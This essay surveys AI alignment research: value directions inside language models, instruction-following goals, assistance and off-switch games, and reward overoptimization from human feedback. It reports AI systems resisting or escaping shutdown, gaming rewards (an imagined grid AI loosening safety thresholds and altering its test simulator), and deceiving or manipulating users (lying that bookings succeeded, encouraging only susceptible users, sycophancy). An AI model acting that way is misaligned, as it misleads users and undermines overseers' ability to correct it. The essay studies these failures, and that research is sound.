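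Besides a learned concept, Byrnes's plan requires engineers to find the part of the system that makes things seem good. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found something resembling a critic in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only "+1" or "−1" as feedback. They then took a paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule and compared the model's activity just before and just after the text satisfied it.

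The resulting direction seems to track whether the model is on course to succeed. The model backtracked less often on maths problems when Jiang and colleagues turned the direction up, and more often when they turned it down. They also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word then had the highest value among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from a near-chance 21%.

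But this direction would probably be the wrong one to edit. Jiang and colleagues think it reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable a word is. When they turned up the value of one option in the user's message, the model didn't choose that option more often. Giving "human flourishing" a high score here might make the model write confidently about flourishing without doing anything to bring it about.

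Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to what Byrnes has in mind. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task. They found a direction in each model that predicted these scores. On tasks they had kept aside, its predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

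They could also change which task Gemma chose, in effect by making one option seem better to it. They added the direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and when they reversed the signs, it chose that same task only about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

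The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model's larger size or different design may explain this. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because most of the leading models are probably larger still.

The direction also depends on which character the model is playing. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones when Gemma acted as its usual helpful assistant, but lower when a prompt told it to be evil. Strengthening the direction seemed to make the evil character more evil. The direction therefore appears to represent what is good from the current character's point of view. Engineers who checked the assistant's values this way couldn't assume the results would hold for another character.

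Steering is often unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible reasons, including that a direction may be entangled with other concepts or may mean something different in a new context. The right amount of steering may also vary from one prompt to the next. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into many features that people can label. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a label can describe when a feature is active without describing what it causes. Researchers also disagree about whether these tools are good for steering. Simple methods did better on an earlier benchmark, AxBench, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform them.

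Wentworth's plan requires engineers to find a search and its target, and there is less evidence that they can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving through a simple grid towards a goal. Researchers could recover a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. That is encouraging, but a square on a grid is far easier to recognise than human flourishing, and according to the paper, there is still no established way to reliably tell what goals an agent has.

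Together, these experiments make the first steps of goal selection look feasible. But Gilg and colleagues only changed single choices, by temporarily boosting particular words in a prompt. Byrnes's plan would require engineers to permanently attach a high value to one concept, in every situation the AI might face, and to know that it was the right concept.

### Doing what the user means

Herd would rather avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a simpler goal. He suggests the first very capable AIs should aim to follow instructions, which he interprets as "do what I mean and check". Such an AI learns what its user tends to mean and explains any important plan before carrying it out. Herd compares it to a good employee who is sure the boss secretly wants a holiday but still wouldn't clear the boss's diary without asking.

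Suppose someone tells the AI to cure cancer and it proposes painlessly killing everyone. The user can say that they wanted people to survive, and the AI can try again. The AI can avoid this disaster without a perfect model of human values, as long as it checks with the user before acting and cares about the answer. Herd also thinks it is easier to model what one person wants right now than what all of humanity wants in the long run.

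The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that if an AI pursues a long-term goal as hard as it can, even a minor flaw in the goal may be disastrous. He thinks developers should instead aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error.

Following instructions may be an easier goal to describe but harder to locate. Engineers can look for the concept "human flourishing" while the AI watches videos. Byrnes points out that to find the concept "I am being helpful", they would have to observe the AI being sincerely helpful, and an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way.

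Herd himself sees several problems. An AI that cares only about its latest instruction, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction, because the change might keep it from fetching the coffee. If engineers instead made it care most about following the next instruction, it would have a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't follow instructions when it is off. Herd tentatively suggests that the AI rank shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the latest instruction third. He says this feels like "a clumsy hack" but notes that current models can already handle ranked goals fairly well.

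The AI also has to know whose instructions count. Skilled users can often get around the restrictions on current models, and training that puts more weight on obedience may make this easier. Even a legitimate user may give foolish or cruel orders, and the danger grows as more people control powerful AIs. By 2025, Herd thought developers were more likely to choose instruction-following than he had once expected, but would find it harder to get right. He still thought it was probably easier than giving an AI human values.

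One of his readers argued that developers will need to do both. Instructions can harm people other than the user in too many ways to list in advance, the reader said, so the AI must be able to weigh other people's interests for itself. Herd replied that developers might well try such a mixture, but that he had expected them to put instructions first so that they could still correct the AI. He hopes people could then use an obedient AI to help them work out how to build one that shares human values.

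## Does uncertainty about human preferences keep an AI deferring to people?

An AI that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. Stuart Russell expects similar trouble from any sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective, and proposes leaving the content of the objective open. He gives three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

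Suppose the robot in the garden starts digging up the roses, and the old man reaches for its off switch. If its fixed goal is a tidy garden, it has a reason to stop him. If its goal is to give him what he wants, and it isn't sure what that is, his reaching for the switch suggests he wants to keep the roses.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal model, now known as an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, which assigns probabilities to the values θ might take. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. The robot uses the person's actions to update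 its beliefs about θ.

As in Bostrom's value learning, the robot's final goal stays fixed and only its beliefs about how to achieve it change. For instance, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee. It should then want them to have coffee but not want any itself.

The person also has a reason to teach, because both of them gain when the robot learns. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But if the robot began by treating every value of a paperclip between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and assumed she was choosing as if alone, it would then estimate the value at 0.75. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead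 makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if they were alone, so it doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

### Why an uncertain machine would accept an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the model to shutdown. The robot has a plan worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

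Without the person's help, the robot can get the average value of the plan, E[U], or 0, whichever is higher. If it waits, a rational person will allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The result is then max(U, 0) in every case, and so on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of U or less than 0. The two sides are equal only if the robot is already sure that the plan can't do harm, or sure that it can't do good.

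Suppose the robot is deciding whether to prune the old man's apple tree. It estimates that pruning is worth +10 to him with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Pruning without asking is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Asking first is worth 7 on average, because he will let the robot go ahead in the good case and stop it in the bad one.

Waiting is better only because his decision carries information about what he wants. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good pruning as before a bad one, the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed. People fall somewhere in between. If the man judges wrongly with probability e, he will sometimes forbid a good pruning and sometimes allow a bad one, so waiting is worth:

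0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

If he is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 6, still better than 4. Once e exceeds 0.3, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong about the tree, the robot does better by pruning without him. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only while the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

Sometimes anyone would want an AI not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But as the machine's judgement improves, it could have the same reason not to defer to an adult.

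According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results also depend on asking having no downside. If the interruption annoyed the old man by 4 units, waiting would be worth only 3, and the robot would prune the tree without asking.

### What happens once the machine has learned

The robot defers because it is unsure what the old man wants, and it will become more certain the longer it lives with him. Suppose pruning the tree is worth 10 if he wants it pruned and −10 if he doesn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Once the robot is 99% sure he wants it pruned, acting alone has an expected value of 9.8, and deferring to him would have an expected value of 9.9 if he never made mistakes. If he errs more than 1% of the time, acting alone has the higher expected value, so the robot will stop deferring.

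In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person with imperfect judgement giving orders to a robot, which inferred her preferences from them and decided whether to obey. The robot obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. She benefited, since a robot that always obeys can't correct her mistakes. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

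Yudkowsky regards the loss of deference as a serious flaw, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. An AI might let people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it may achieve the goal better by observing people to learn what they know, then pursuing the goal without them. If it expects to learn this later, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

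The apple tree shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, study the man for a week without losing anything by waiting, and learn for certain whether he wants the tree pruned. It would then prune only if he does. This plan is worth 7 on average, while deferring to a man who is wrong one time in ten is worth only 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the plan, and they say that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

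Uncertainty that the AI can never resolve doesn't ensure that it keeps deferring to people either. If it can't find out whether people want paperclips or staples, it can split its production evenly between them, and it may expect this to satisfy people's preferences better than anything they would do after switching it off.

Russell's side can reply that a machine that really knew our preferences would be right to act on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that such a robot "knows exactly what it is supposed to do", so it should prevent any mistake it expects the person to make. They add that an off switch could still be useful, because the person may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

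This is a good reply if the machine's learning leads it to our actual preferences. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour that is, so it has reason to study people and accept their corrections, but nothing it learns about colour will make it doubt its goal of making paperclips.

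The dispute therefore depends on whether engineers can give a machine a prior, and a way of interpreting evidence, that will lead it to learn what people want. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do this. If somebody did, he says, people could let the AI learn as fast as it could, and deference would matter much less.

### Mistakes the machine can't consider

Even a simple programming error can prevent a robot from finding the right answer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. With that error, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or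 1.

This robot is uncertain about θ and treats the person's orders as evidence about it. But no value of θ would make it choose the safe action or obey an order to shut down. The disastrous case, in which the robot is faulty and θ is 1, happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person would do better not to use the robot.

A robot can also fail because its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the old man wants to protect a nest in the apple tree, but the robot's model of his preferences covers only fruit, shade and appearance. If no combination of these explains his order to leave the tree alone, the robot will treat the order as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes served the person worse than blind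 obedience would have. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than blind obedience.

This supports another reply from Russell's side, that engineers can keep the prior broad. A broad prior would help the robot that overlooked the nest, but it doesn't help with errors nobody thought to include, such as Carey's plus sign. Carey also objects that a machine can't reason about every possible world and set of values, so engineers will have to use shortcuts, any of which may contain a mistake. A prior can also be too broad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies reduces its value to the person, and does so more sharply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

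A robot might be able to detect that its model of human preferences is wrong. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them, and keep obeying if it couldn't. This improved the results when the model was missing features. But Carey points out that a robot with a faulty world model could pass such a test. If it can't tell shutting down from pausing, it may correctly predict every order to "stop", then pause each time it should shut down.

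*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate among researchers over whether it is an advantage or a flaw that this kind of obedience depends on what the machine believes. Carey would rather not rely on those beliefs at all, and proposes a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify. In the game with the sign error, a robot hard-coded to obey shutdown orders was worth 0.9 to the person on average. But when the faulty robot could avoid the place where the order would reach it, it did, so the robot also needs a reason to keep the module working.

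*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further in separating safety from the task. It proves that an agent maximising a single running total of reward can't meet all the standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where it could shut down or tamper with its reward. The paper proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task, much as Herd ranks shutdown above the latest instruction.

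In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether shutdown is as hard as these arguments suggest. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI might similarly have several goals, including respect for human preferences, that outweigh staying switched on. That is possible, but engineers would have to give it those goals and make them strong enough. Thorstad also warns that existing technical solutions make systems perform worse, and wants better evidence of the danger before developers accept that loss in performance.

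### When the machine sees more than the person

In the original off-switch game, the person knows whether the plan is good. Garber and colleagues studied what happens when the person and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

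| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that fully shares her goals should act without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

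The assistant could solve this by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that is told can safely make the decision alone. But in some cases, limited communication makes the best assistant defer less, and so does giving the person more information or the assistant less.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which asking a human for approval wouldn't prevent harm. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so its planned fast grasp would probably topple the stack. The grasp is worth −840 on average with a damaged bracket and +430 with a sound one. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so she values the plan at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She would therefore approve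 it if asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot goes ahead with the harmful grasp even though it has detected the damage.

If she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it. Over repeated rounds she may learn this, or learn about the danger from the accidents. The example is also somewhat artificial, because Tong's robot can only proceed or ask. A robot that could abandon its own plan, as in the original off-switch game, would do so here. But people fairly often approve requests they can't judge, and an off switch does little good when they do.

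Even an assistant with the right goals may have reasons to keep information from people. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify three in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. The assistant might hide details from someone who makes more mistakes when given all of them. It might restrict what a person sees to learn her preferences from how she responds, although it doesn't need to if she can tell it what she wants. It might also hide some information to signal something more important that only it knows. Anyone who discovered this would find it hard to distinguish from deception by an AI with bad goals.

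### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, within a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both receive a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each error.

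An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero instead separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and during training a search like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to find good moves. The predicted blueprint is a simple preference model, and the assistant's plans score well if they bring the house closer to it.

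Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated person, based partly on recordings of five people playing. Working alone, the simulated person took 245 building actions and completed 90% of the house. With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person took 179 actions and about 93% of the house was completed, of which the assistant built roughly a quarter. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% of the house and saved the simulated person about four actions.

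Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also liked how it responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Russell hopes for this behaviour, where a correction changes the machine's estimate of what the person wants. But the assistant had no off switch to disable, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would accept shutdown.

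The game also shows how much the reward function matters. To try to make the standard method work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. In the long run, the two together get at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have produced. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists think they aren't. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a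 suitable algorithm and their preferences don't depend on what the assistant did earlier, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions fast enough for a robot to use as it works, but only for problems in which one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty.

All of this assumes Russell's first principle, that the machine already aims to satisfy human preferences. An assistance game specifies how a machine with that aim should behave, but not how engineers can give a machine the aim or check whether it has it.

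AssistanceZero's aim came from a training score based on the true blueprint, but nobody has a blueprint of what the old man wants. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a substitute for training language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which could read the task description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to fool the user, since the judge would know the real task. But the assistant would learn to satisfy the judge, and real users often want things they would never think to put in a task description.

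## What goes wrong if the AI keeps learning its goal from people's reactions?

Without a blueprint of what someone wants, engineers have to learn a training score from people's reactions, such as ratings and comparisons. That score will be wrong in places, and an AI that searches hard for high scores will tend to find those places. It may also find that it can raise its score by changing the people whose reactions it learns from.

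### The best of a hundred plans

Suppose the robot thinks of 100 ways for the old man to spend his afternoon, and picks the one its preference model scores highest. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score adds an independent error with the same spread:

score = true value + error

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The scores vary more than the true values do, by a factor of √2, so the winning plan scores about 3.5. It may have won because it is good or because its error was large. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for separating the two, which here becomes:

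expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

Since the two variances are equal, half the score is real, and the plan is worth about 1.8. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, in which the robot overestimates the plan but the old man still has a much better afternoon than a random plan would give him. If the robot considers 10,000 plans, the top-scoring plan scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7, so searching harder still helps.

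The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means a few of them are enormous. Incomes are heavy-tailed, for example, because one billionaire can earn more than a whole town. Suppose the errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve. The winner among 100 plans typically scores in the dozens but has a true value of only about 0.06. Among 10,000 plans, the winner typically scores in the thousands and has a true value below 0.001. The winning plan is almost always the one with the largest error, so the robot does about as well as it would by picking at random.

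Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They also examined two openly available preference models and found that the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too. This is mildly reassuring, but their good result also requires the errors to be independent of true value, which they doubt holds in practice. They also warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

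### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models to predict its choices. They then optimised for a smaller model's score, either by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the large model.

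The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the learned score went on rising. For picking the best of n answers, the curve fitted a simple formula:

true gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally produce. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the preference model. According to the formula, the gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Independent bell-curve errors could not produce this fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that a worse problem was also present.

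Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate preference model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for these methods. Correcting for their tendency to favour long answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived this rule for the best achievable gain:

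true gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Once the KL divergence that the engineers allow passes roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, optimising harder brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. If this rule continued to hold, going from 300,000 comparisons to 90 billion would increase the gain by only about 41%. The experiments again used a language model in place of human judges, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for people.

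### Why testing the score isn't enough

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a preference model's accuracy on comparisons it didn't see in training doesn't guarantee good results once an AI is optimised to score highly on that model. Those comparisons cover mostly ordinary answers, whereas optimisation leads the AI to unusual ones that score very highly.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much a score's errors on the best answers matter. In its simplified model, a score that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly can misgrade all the others and still lead to nearly the best possible results under moderate optimisation. If the score ranks the very best answers in reverse order, results look acceptable at first and then collapse. A score that passes a test on typical answers could therefore still fail badly in use.

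*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained on those scores learned to apologise persistently, until training broke down. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a subtler failure in a model trained to answer legal questions. After training, its answers were longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon, which would probably have made them look better to a client. But on 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

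These failures did little damage, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the damage grows with the AI's abilities. They imagine an AI that maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes risk a blackout that an incompetent AI could not have caused.

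Engineers could patch this score once they saw the problem, but there are too many possible problems to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed score would need to contain an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences for a very capable AI to pursue it safely. One condition is that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others, except perhaps those in the same cluster. Real preferences are far more patterned than that, and preference models rely on those patterns, so the proof is better evidence of how a fixed score could fail than of how likely it is to fail.

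### Letting users correct the score

If no fixed score is safe, engineers might let people's reactions keep changing it. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, suggest this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience. They want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, because a judge who rates a plan before seeing its results can't recognise a strategy better than the ones they already know. But someone who has eaten a cake can judge it without knowing how to bake.

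In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a user might ask an AI to improve their fitness. A neural network would turn this request into a reward based on signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the mix of signals based on how satisfied the user said they were. If an AI were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another, and accept that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

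Byrnes (2025) objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that such an AI would learn to get the feedback by whatever means worked. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the AI could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it includes the user's reported satisfaction, a powerful AI could extort good ratings, in Byrnes's example through kidnapping. Byrnes argues that even with 100 signals to combine, adjusting the mix doesn't help if every possible mix has loopholes like these.

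Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice and correct problems, as engineers do with AI systems today. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an AI can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it.

Training an AI on users' reactions may teach it to deceive them better, because a trick they don't notice can bring a good rating. A defender of the proposal could reply that the AI would be too weak to coerce anyone while it was still forming its values, and that it would learn not to try tricks because each attempt would annoy the user. This is plausible only for tricks that users notice.

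### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns from users' ratings. They started with Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

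In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling. In another setting, people described temptations such as drug use or theft and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

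Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers next varied how many simulated users did. They gave some a background suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and made the others independent-minded people who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most reward because it gets good ratings from both groups.

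The obvious remedies did less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the outright lies, but the model learned to nudge people away from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

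Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often found no change in the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests found no change at all. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing.

All these users were simulated, and some were unrealistic. For example, in a setting where users asked whether to try something risky, the risky choice always turned out to be pleasant. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that used real people. It found that training on human feedback can make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right.

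OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. Its tests before release had looked good, but none had specifically measured sycophancy. The public spotted the flattery quickly because so many people received it, and would probably have taken much longer if the model had flattered only one user in fifty.

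### Which preferences should the AI satisfy?

Even if nobody lies and the robot predicts the old man's ratings perfectly, its influence on him can still be a problem. He would now rate an afternoon of gardening 8 out of 10 and an afternoon of television 3. Over several months, the robot could encourage him to watch more television until he rated television 9 and gardening 4.

| | His present preferences | His preferences after the change |
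|---|---|---|
| **Gardening** | 8 | 4 |
| **Television** | 3 | 9 |

If the robot maximises whatever rating he gives at the time, it should change him, because 9 is more than 8. That would be bad by his present preferences. The instruction "satisfy his preferences" doesn't specify which column to use, and the robot can't work that out by learning more about him.

Almost anything a robot does will affect a person's preferences, so it can't just leave them alone. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran review the evidence in *Constructive Alignment*. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they chose more highly, especially if they had no strong preference before. They are also more willing to accept a medical treatment when a doctor tells them the chance of survival rather than the equivalent chance of death. So even asking people what they want can influence their answer.

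Kanwal and Tran also distinguish several layers of preference, from momentary wants to practical goals, a person's sense of identity, and broad values. The robot might satisfy the old man's wish to rest every afternoon while slowly weakening his sense of himself as a gardener. Ratings at the end of each afternoon would mostly reflect the wish to rest.

One proposal is to judge an AI partly by how it changes people's preferences over time. Among other things, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should not result from manipulation. This standard explains what is wrong with the television plan better than any single rating could, but engineers would still need a way to measure whether an AI meets it.

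### What the remedies leave unsolved

The most common remedy is to limit optimisation. Developers reduce the reward by more the further the model's behaviour moves from where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: with the right limit, even a poor score can leave people better off than having no AI. Finding that limit is harder, because engineers can't see when the true score begins to fall. A tighter limit also gives up more of what the AI could have achieved.

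The penalty can fail altogether if errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that a model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally do something that gets an enormous score. Its average reward would be very high, yet the penalty would be close to zero because its usual behaviour had hardly changed. A cap on the reward would block this strategy, but it wouldn't correct errors below the cap.

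Engineers can also improve the score where errors matter most. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a checklist for each question and refine it by comparing excellent answers. On medical questions, the refined checklists raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the answers, so the gain shows closer agreement with GPT-4.1 and not necessarily with doctors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the score throughout training so the model can't keep exploiting one fixed flaw, such as extra credit for apologies. Neither method helps much if the AI has already changed what people prefer, because the new score will reflect the change.

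Another option is to reward an AI only for short-term results, so that it has nothing to gain from slowly changing a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a version of this called MONA. Byrnes accepts that it might prevent some dangerous plans, but thinks it gives up the long-term planning that makes such AI useful. Short-term rewards also don't prevent manipulation within a single conversation. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models learned to manipulate people in conversations only one or two exchanges long.

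Developers could penalise the AI for influencing people, but they would first have to decide how each person would have changed without it. A penalty on all influence would also rule out the kind people want. A music teacher changes what a pupil enjoys, for example, and a doctor who helps someone stop smoking changes what they crave. To penalise only harmful influence, developers would have to make the judgement they were hoping to avoid about which changes are harmful.

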